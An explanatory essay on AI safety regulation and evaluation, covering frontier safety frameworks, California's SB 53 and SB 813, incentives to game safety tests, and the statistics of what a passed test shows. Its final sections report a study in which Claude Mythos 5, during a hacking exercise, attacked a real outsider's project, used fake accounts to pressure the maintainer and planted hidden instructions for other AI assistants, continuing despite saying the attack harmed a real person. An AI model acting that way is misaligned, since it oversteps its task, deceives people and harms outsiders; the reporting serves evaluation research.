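Developers also give themselves credit for low scores. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with severe risks, and most set capability thresholds. The company promises stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

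Under the European Commission's Code this becomes a commitment for signatories. They define measurable tiers of risk for each of the four named risks, in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the current model's level. They also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. Writing $\hat{K}(s)$ for the measured capability of model $s$, and $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ for the thresholds, the required level of safeguards is

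$$L(s) = \text{the number of thresholds } c_i \text{ with } \hat{K}(s) \geq c_i.$$

A model that scores just under $c_2$ gets the safeguards for $c_1$. If the score is low because the test is weak, the company underestimates the danger and also does less about it.

There is still a good argument for thresholds. Safeguards block some harmless requests, as coders using Claude Fable 5 found, and they cost money to build and run. A small model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need a weapons filter. Thresholds also make a company commit to a rule before it knows the result, when it has less reason to bend the rule for a particular product.

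How a company treats an unclear result matters most. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at the lower level. Under this approach a developer has to show that a model is weak enough for lighter safeguards, and a sloppy test should not count as evidence. If safeguards instead start only when a test proves the danger, a developer whose sloppy test misses it avoids them entirely. When signatories of the Code judge whether a risk is acceptable, they have to allow for weak elicitation and for the track record of similar assessments.

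California has made these promises partly enforceable. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds and how it applies safeguards based on its assessments. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

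SB 53 is much better at making developers apply the safeguards their test results call for than at ensuring those results are accurate. A company that measures a dangerous model with a weak test, gets a low result and applies the lighter safeguards may have kept every promise it made. The Attorney General would have to show that the company's framework promised a better test, or that the company misled the public about the risk. The developer also chooses the thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains any material change. A $1 million fine is very small for a large developer, which the law defines as one with revenue above $500 million a year. The risk of embarrassment and private lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent.

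### From a shield to a piece of evidence in California

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law dropped this requirement. Another California bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, left audits voluntary and at first offered developers a very large reward for being audited.

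SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on occupational therapy, as the heading of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025) still shows. On 26 March, McNerney replaced its contents with a proposal for the Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence.

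An affirmative defence defeats a claim even when the injured person proves everything the law normally requires. Suppose a patient proves that a developer's carelessness caused an injury. Under the March draft, the developer would still win by producing a certificate valid on the day of the injury, unless the patient could prove intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury described this as a "certification shield". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called it "near total immunity" and pointed out that it protected more than the developer. A taxi company that put certified self-driving software on the road after noticing serious safety problems would also escape a negligence claim over a pedestrian's death.

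The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation after one of its certified models caused significant harm, but the first victims would already have lost their claims. Groups opposed to the bill, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, added that a developer would stay protected even while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

A group of academics and civil-society experts who supported the bill told the committee that AI changes too fast for an ordinary agency to regulate and that independent experts could revise their standards more quickly. Certification was voluntary, so developers needed some incentive to seek it. The committee suggested that trust might be enough, since customers and government buyers would value a certificate. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already take good standards into account, so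 a developer that met a demanding standard could tell the jury. A complete defence would then mainly benefit developers who had met a standard too weak to persuade a jury.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says the 1 May version of the bill instead creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person introduced admissible evidence that the court found to contradict this. Only developers would benefit, so the taxi company in the committee's example would lose its protection.

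The value of this presumption is hard to estimate. A plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption that any contrary evidence can overcome adds little to the burden on a plaintiff who has such evidence. It would have mattered most to plaintiffs who had no access to the developer's records and could show only that the product had failed in a way that careful companies normally prevent.

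LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a Senate committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025. It returned in January 2026 with a state commission on AI standards and a new name for certifiers, "independent verification organizations", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By June the bill no longer included the presumption of care. On 1 July the Assembly's privacy committee added a clause on what an audit would mean in court, and on 24 August McNerney dropped the commission and its two tiers of safety standards. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

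Under the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

| Version | What the developer shows | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | A certificate valid at the time of injury | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
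| 1 May 2025 | A certificate valid at the time of injury | The court assumes due care until it sees contrary evidence |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | An audit done to an identified standard | The court weighs it with the other evidence |

In a hypothetical case, a certified AI scheduling tool loses urgent referrals at a hospital, and a patient is treated too late. Three weeks earlier, an engineer at the developer had warned by email that the tool was dropping records, but her manager put off the repair. Under the first draft, the patient loses, because delaying a repair is careless but probably not intentional misconduct. Under the second, the email overcomes the presumption and the case goes ahead on the evidence. The law as signed contains no presumption. The developer may cite its audit and the patient may cite the email, and a jury would probably give more weight to the email because it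 came later and concerned the fault that caused the harm.

The final wording gives weight to the performance of an audit without mentioning whether the developer passed. An unfavorable audit should therefore be as relevant as a favorable one, and a plaintiff's lawyer will want to see it. The law defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The July version had referred to an audit "on the system or model", but those words are missing from the signed text. A company could have excellent controls and a dangerous model, so even a favorable audit may be better evidence of the company's care than of its product's safety.

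The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised a different problem. Since the August amendments, the state no longer writes safety standards, but the court clause still depends on standards "identified" under the law, which requires no formal process for identifying them. The complaint is sound because the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organizations, and until then a developer may have no identified standard to use. The developer could still offer an audit as ordinary evidence, but the clause would not apply.

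The alliance also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, because a jury might wonder why a defendant had none. It asked for a rule that the absence of an audit could not by itself prove fault. SB 813 grants about half of this request. Nobody has to undergo an audit to sell AI in California, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but a plaintiff might still mention the missing audit. That seems fair, since a developer has the right to mention a good one. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* stresses that the framework, which takes effect on 1 January, is voluntary.

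### Credit for finding a fault, and audits without credit

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation itself through testing, including adversarial testing or red-teaming (attacks by people hired to find weaknesses). The defence also covers violations it discovers through user feedback, or through an internal review if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

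The Texas defence protects a company that tests its system and finds a fault, whereas California's first draft would have protected a company whose certifier found nothing wrong. The Texas approach therefore gives a developer less reason to prefer an easy test. The defence does not itself require the company to repair the fault, though a separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the Attorney General notifies them. The Act also covers only a short list of violations. Several of them require intent, such as building a system in order to discriminate unlawfully, and testing seldom reveals intent. Because only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, the defence doesn't help a developer against an injured person who sues for negligence.

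SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026, drops the incentive and requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire outside auditors every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker had not yet acted on the bill when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, but the committee noted that he had signalled he would sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The auditors report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

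Under this scheme, a clean report gives a developer no legal defence. The developer still has a reason to want a clean report, because a bad one gives the Attorney General a place to start an investigation. Because the audit is mandatory, Illinois also gets reports on developers that would never have paid for a voluntary audit, even to gain legal protection, and these may be the developers that most need one. The scheme's weakness is that the auditor mainly checks compliance with the law and with a framework the developer wrote, and a developer can comply fully with a framework that sets its thresholds too high.

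The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), still a House bill in December 2026, would let developers meet federal requirements in place of duties under state law. This would give developers one set of rules instead of several. But if an evaluation or audit were enough to prove federal compliance, one mistaken result could also exempt a developer from separate checks by states such as Illinois.

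## What credit pays a developer to do

Permission to release, lighter duties and protection in court are all rewards for a good evaluation result. A developer can improve its result by making the model safer or by gaming the test, and often the same engineers would do either job. The effect of credit on safety therefore depends on which job it leads them to spend more effort on.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in jobs that combine several tasks. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, writing and speech. In the economists' model, rewarding one task also changes how workers divide their effort among tasks, and the damage depends on how strongly the tasks compete for their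 attention. The model can also include effort that changes only the measure, such as manipulating company accounts, and gaming a safety test is this kind of effort.

### Real safety work and gaming

A small version of their model fits a developer that wants regulatory credit. Let $a$ be the amount of real safety work and let $g$ now stand for the amount of gaming, with neither below zero. The regulator sees only the score, $a + g$. Each unit of real safety is worth $b$ to the developer even without credit, because it brings fewer lawsuits and more trust from customers. Each unit of score earns credit worth $\beta$. The developer chooses $a$ and $g$ to maximise

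$$ba + \beta(a+g) - \left(\frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{k g^2}{2} + \gamma a g\right).$$

The bracketed expression is the developer's cost. A low $k$ means that gaming costs the developer little. The last term, $\gamma a g$, measures how much the two kinds of work interfere with each other, for example because they need the same staff in the weeks before release. We assume that $0 \le \gamma < 1$ and $k > \gamma^2$. The second condition makes the cost function strictly convex, which Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume, so the developer has a single best choice.

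Suppose first that the developer does no gaming. One more unit of real work earns $b + \beta$ and costs $a$, so the developer stops at $a = b + \beta$. A first small amount of gaming would earn $\beta$ per unit, but it would also make the real work more expensive, by $\gamma a = \gamma(b+\beta)$ per unit. Gaming pays only if $\beta > \gamma(b+\beta)$, which means that credit must exceed the threshold

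$$\beta^* = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Above the threshold the developer does both kinds of work, until the gain from a little more of either equals its cost: $b + \beta = a + \gamma g$ and $\beta = kg + \gamma a$. Solving these two equations gives

$$a = \frac{bk + \beta(k-\gamma)}{k-\gamma^2}, \qquad g = \frac{\beta(1-\gamma) - \gamma b}{k-\gamma^2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so once gaming has begun, more credit reduces real safety whenever $k < \gamma$, that is, when gaming takes little effort compared with how much it disrupts real work.

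Take $b = 1$, $k = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.4$. The threshold is then $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.667.

| Value of credit, $\beta$ | Real safety work, $a$ | Gaming, $g$ | Score, $a+g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.667 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 1.667 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Credit works as its supporters hope up to the threshold of 0.667. Between 0.667 and 1, the score doubles while real safety falls by a third. At a credit of 1, the developer still does slightly more real work than it would with no credit (1.11 against 1), but above about 1.07 the public is less safe than it would be without credit. At 1.667 real work stops. The model and the numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual developer, but they show that increasing a helpful credit can make it harmful.

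The score rises by one unit for each unit of credit below the threshold and by five units above it, so the regulator sees the fastest improvement while real safety is falling.

If $\gamma = 0$, gaming doesn't interfere with real work. Gaming then begins with the first unit of credit, but real safety is $b + \beta$, so it always rises with credit. At $\beta = 1$, with $b$ and $k$ as before, the developer does 2 units of real work and 4 of gaming. Two-thirds of the score comes from gaming, but real safety is twice what it would be without credit. A regulator could therefore have good reason to keep giving credit for a badly inflated score, provided the gaming doesn't take resources away from safety work.

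Making the test harder to game raises $k$. When $k$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, with $\gamma$ at 0.4 and credit at 1, real safety rises from 1.11 to 1.76 and gaming falls from 2.22 to 0.59. The score also falls, from 3.33 to 2.35, so a regulator that judged the new test by its scores would think safety had got worse. The threshold $\beta^*$ doesn't depend on $k$, so making the test harder to game reduces gaming without changing the level of credit at which it starts.

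Some credit weakens the developer's own reasons for safety, $b$. One such reason is fear of lawsuits, much of which would be removed by a legal shield like the one in the first draft of California's SB 813. Suppose a shield worth 0.667 also cuts $b$ from 1 to 0.5. With $k$ at 0.25 and $\gamma$ at 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.33, real safety drops from 1.67 to 0.28, and the score rises to 2.5. A cash prize of the same value would not change $b$ and would do far less damage.

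### Work that no test covers

A developer can also neglect safety without gaming the test, by working only on what it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the builder can move effort freely between the two and the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all the effort away from care.

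Their result assumes that the builder would do some good work without a bonus, as note 9 of their paper assumes for teachers. It also assumes that effort on speed and effort on care are perfect substitutes. An AI developer's efforts are less interchangeable. Safety teams share a budget, but a biologist who tests for weapons knowledge can't easily take over computer security. The case for giving no credit at all is therefore weaker for AI than for the builder.

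Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same idea to an AI system and the company that trains it. Quality has many dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them. Its objective combines the score with the company's real goals. They prove that the AI puts no more effort into any untested dimension than the company would ideally want, and usually less, so the overall result is worse than the ideal.

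The conclusion applies to a regulator and a developer only by analogy, and the proof depends heavily on the fixed budget. If total effort can't grow, extra effort on tested dimensions must come from untested ones. In the two-task model with $\gamma = 0$, by contrast, credit increases total effort. Wang and Huang also compare their AI with an ideal one and don't ask whether it would do better with no evaluation. They allow that work on a tested dimension may improve an untested one, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

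Their second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools such as a browser or a payment system. Each tool adds a dimension to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. Suppose every pair interacts and evaluators can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 dimensions (10 tools and 45 pairs), and 50 checks cover about 91 per cent of them. With 100 tools there are 5,050, and 500 checks cover about 10 per cent. In general, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

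The counting is right, but it treats every interaction as separate and equally worth testing. An evaluator could start with the dangerous pairs, and many of the others may hardly matter. Wang and Huang add that distortion must eventually exceed any given level as coverage falls. This step is weaker because it relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage shrinks, which they do not state in their first theorem. Even so, if a developer earns credit for a model with 10 tools and later connects it to 100, the original evaluation covers much less of what the model can do.

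### Testing as a gamble

A developer may also submit a model that it knows to be unsafe and hope for a false pass. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the test passes such a model, $R$ the value of the credit and $C$ the cost of an attempt. The attempt is profitable on average if $\alpha R > C$, so deterrence requires

$$\alpha \leq \frac{C}{R}.$$

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derived essentially this rule for regulators of new drugs and other innovations. He argues that good ideas are scarce but bad ones are almost unlimited, so a test that makes bad proposals profitable will attract a great many of them. If the test satisfies the rule, people who know their product is bad won't apply, and the regulator doesn't need to know how many such people there are.

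Suppose an attempt to pass the evaluation costs $2 million and the credit is worth $200 million. The false-pass rate must not exceed 1 per cent, or a developer with an unsafe model will profit on average from trying. At 5 per cent, it gains $10 million on average, a profit of $8 million after the cost of the attempt. At 1 per cent it breaks even, and at 0.5 per cent it loses $1 million.

The condition also shows why a test can be strict enough for one kind of credit and too lax for another. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that passes 5 per cent of useless drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. If 20 useless drugs were tested for every effective one, and the trial passed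 80 per cent of effective drugs, 56 per cent of approved drugs would be useless. Similarly, a safety test strict enough to earn a small reduction in a fine may be far too lax to decide whether a model goes on sale.

A stricter test also fails more good products, so it isn't always better. The rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) gives a false-pass rate of around 15 per cent for an average late-stage drug trial, three times the conventional 5 per cent, because such trials cost a lot compared with what approval is worth. According to Tetenov's 2014 paper, a regulator that believes some applicants have good products should make the test slightly more lenient still and accept that a few developers with bad products will apply. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator chooses its threshold to minimise a combination of false passes and false fails.

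The rule is weaker for AI developers than for Tetenov's applicants, because developers often don't know whether their model is safe. In one of his examples, a proponent believes its product has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful and a 10 per cent chance of being good. Approval is worth 10 to the proponent if the product is good and nothing if it is harmful, and a trial costs 0.5. Under a test set by the rule, the proponent expects a profit of 0.34 and the regulator expects a loss of 0.06. The rule fails because the proponent's payoff rises so steeply with quality that even a small chance of a big success justifies the cost of the trial. A developer hoping to dominate a market with its next model may be in the same position.

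The false-pass rate is also harder to estimate for AI than for drugs. A drug trial assigns patients at random, so statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug would pass by luck. A dangerous model can also pass because the testers never thought of the right prompt, and no formula gives the chance of that. A regulator that can't estimate $\alpha$ can still deter bad attempts by keeping $R$ small, for instance with a cap on the credit, or by making the developer bear more of the losses if its model later causes harm.

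### Cheap retries

Deterrence depends on the cost of one more attempt. Much of the $2 million in the example might go to building the test setup, so that each further attempt costs only $100,000. As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If the false-pass rate is 1 per cent and attempts are independent, ten attempts cost at most $2.9 million and give about a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one pass, which is worth about $19 million. If the developer may continue until it passes, it needs 100 attempts on average and spends about $11.9 million to obtain credit worth $200 million. To make this unprofitable, the regulator would have to cut the false-pass rate per attempt to about 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of the original limit.

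A model that gives dangerous answers to half the questions will probably fail again if retested, so these odds may be too high. But a developer can make small changes between attempts, and if it learns why the model failed, each attempt may have a better chance than the last.

Bates and colleagues calculate a similar effect for drugs, using simplified versions of US approval rules and a total trial cost of $50 million. A placebo would be approved about once in 1,600 attempts if the company must succeed in two trials, and about once in 20 if success in either trial is enough. For a drug worth $10 billion, a company with a placebo has an expected loss of $44 million under the first rule and an expected profit of $444 million under the second. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator seldom comes close to the looser rule, but the comparison shows how much the company's expected profit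 depends on whether a failed trial counts against it.

However, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that whether a regulator needs to correct for repeated tests depends on how research costs grow with the number of tests. If research costs the same however many hypotheses a company tests, the regulator should tighten the standard for each one, for example by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is necessary. In the AI example, a developer that paid the full $2 million for every retry would only break even on each, so it would have no reason to continue.

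Another solution is to count every attempt towards one running total of evidence. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design rewards so that a company with a bad product can't profit on average, no matter when it stops testing. The total starts at 1 and, if the product is bad, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The regulator can promise rewards at several levels, as long as the sum of each reward divided by its level is no more than the cost of entry. If entry costs $2 million, it could offer $20 million at level 20 and another $100 million at level 100, since each reward divided by its level is $1 million.

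Under this scheme a failed test lowers the running total, so a developer can't erase a failure by trying again. The guarantee depends on the regulator seeing all the results, including those from the developer's private tests. It also assumes that the developer pays the whole cost at the start, and the statistics depend on a reliable account of how an unsafe model would behave in the test.

### Reasons not to look

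The analysis so far assumes that the developer wants to run a test, but it may prefer not to, because some of the most useful safety work makes its results worse. Good elicitation, for example, can reveal a dangerous ability that careless testing would miss. In the two-task model, real work always raises the score. Suppose instead that each unit of searching for dangers lowers the score by one. The developer then gains $b - \beta$ from each unit, so it doesn't search at all once the credit is worth as much to it as its own reasons for safety.

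The same thing can happen without credit for passing, if finding a danger only adds duties. For example, a developer might see a 10 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous ability. A proper search costs $1 million. If the search finds the danger, the law requires safeguards that cost $30 million. If the danger exists but nobody finds it, the developer expects to lose $20 million from lawsuits and lost sales.

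| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Searches | $1 million + 10% of $30 million = $4 million |
| Doesn't search | 10% of $20 million = $2 million |

The developer saves $2 million by not searching for the dangerous ability. If that ability would also do $500 million of harm to other people, searching would prevent an expected $50 million of harm for an extra $2 million, but the developer would still have no financial reason to search. Making the search free wouldn't change this, because the expected cost of the duties alone is higher than the expected loss from doing nothing.

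A developer that knowingly released a faulty model also looks worse in court than one that didn't know about the fault, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody writes the test report. This argument from incentives doesn't show how many developers avoid looking for faults. Some will look anyway, because their staff care about the answer or they fear a much larger loss later.

One way the regulator can restore the incentive is by making discovery cheaper, as Texas does when it protects a company that finds its own violation. If the duties after a discovery cost $5 million instead of $30 million, the search has an expected total cost of $1.5 million and becomes worthwhile. But if the cheaper duties are also weaker, the public loses some of the benefit of finding the danger.

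The regulator can instead require the $30 million safeguards from every developer that hasn't shown they are unnecessary, the principle Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Not searching then costs the developer $30 million, while searching still costs $4 million on average, so the developer searches. But this makes a good result valuable again. A developer whose dangerous model falsely passes would save $30 million and expect to lose $20 million later, so the false pass is worth $10 million. If an attempt costs $1 million, the test must pass no more than 10 per cent of dangerous models, or developers will gamble on passing by luck.

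### When a rule for one company changes another's work

Many AI products involve two companies, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a use such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety only for the second company. In the paper's model, customers pay more for safer products, the companies share the revenue, and each company's safety costs rise with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

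Suppose all costs and revenues have a weight of 1, as in their simplest numbers, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety and the product reaches 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.49, the general developer can stop its safety work, because it knows that the specialist will make up the difference rather than lose the product. Final safety falls to 0.49, the general developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

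Under the same formulas, a weaker rule can reduce safety by more than the drop from 0.5 to 0.49. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect whenever the two companies share revenue, provided that costs are quadratic and only the specialist is regulated. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of safety can't have this effect.

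They also prove that suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. In the same example, if the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Each would have preferred to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance. This is a good argument for keeping some duties on the developer of a general model even when the company that adapts it has passed its own test.

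The proofs assume that the regulator can observe actual safety and enforce the minimum perfectly. A real test can be noisy or gamed, so the specialist might pass it without meeting the minimum, and nobody would then make up for the safety work that the general developer had stopped doing.

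## What a passed test can and cannot show

A regulator that can't observe a model's actual safety has to infer it from test results. Inferring that a model is safe because it passed requires four assumptions: that the testers ran enough trials, that the trials resembled real use, that the testers drew out everything the model can do, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Any of these can be false even if every number in the test report is correct.

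### Enough trials

Suppose a model has a fixed chance $p$ of failing on each run, and testers see no failures in $n$ independent runs. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

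$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The limit is the highest failure rate that the testers can't rule out, not their best estimate, and the true rate may be zero. Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on the harm they cause, since a regulator might tolerate that many rude answers but not one working recipe for a nerve agent.

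Safety tests usually fall near the top of this table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Many test reports also don't state how uncertain their results are. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

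The rule also assumes independent runs. If testers run 50 prompts 20 times each, they have 1,000 runs but only 50 prompts. If some prompts nearly always cause a failure and others never do, a clean record limits the share of bad prompts only to about 6 per cent. The same caution applies to one of the best recent results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found no attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 to send malicious code to an outsider in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each run three times. Treating all 300 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 1 per cent. If the three runs of an exercise tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 3 per cent.

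Jones and colleagues try to get more out of a small sample by using near misses. They don't just record whether a prompt produced a harmful answer. They measure the probability that it would, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a short test might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The method then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$.
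2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ would reach, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for rare maxima such as record floods. Tests on older Claude models used prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Forecasts from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest risk among 90,000 prompts in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sample sizes tried, forecasts were that close in 72 per cent of cases. The method underestimated the true risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

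A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but it is much better than a clean record alone, which gives no estimate. Jones and colleagues also found that a harmful answer can become likely across many prompts even when no single prompt is likely to produce one, as with repeated jailbreak attempts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about when the most dangerous prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test, which is still far smaller than a real deployment. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt.

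### Tests that resemble use

More trials can't reveal what happens in situations the test leaves out. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test task can stand in for a dangerous one only if any model that fails the test task is also unable to do the dangerous one. If the model could cause the harm by another route, its failure on the test is weak evidence of safety. They think testers who know the field well might meet this demanding condition for human misuse, but see no clear way to meet it for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes no human would consider.

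During a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted a harmful change to a real stranger's project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Nobody had asked it to attack anyone outside the exercise. In its reasoning, it treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

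Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in simulation. They stopped the replay just before the attack and added up to 16 facts to the model's summary of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation directly. The more facts they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

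Mythos 5 would have done well here on a test made of questions, because it answered correctly even though it acted wrongly. China's filing test consists of questions and answers, so it would probably miss this kind of gap between a model's answers and its actions. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where they had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But the gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers.

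The 100 simulated exercises provide broader evidence. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, which gave the model an incentive to break the rules.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
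| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the scores probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because something blocked it. One obstacle in these exercises was getting an email account or a login for a code-sharing site. A company that connects GPT-5.5 to a working mailbox removes that obstacle, and the model may then score above zero. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be out of bounds, a reason that new tools wouldn't remove. These explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they actually stopped, so the distinction is tentative.

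Task length also matters. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory before the planned end of the exercise in 153 of its 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think that its 8 per cent might have been higher in longer tests. Users who leave an agent running for days would be relying on behaviour that the testers never saw.

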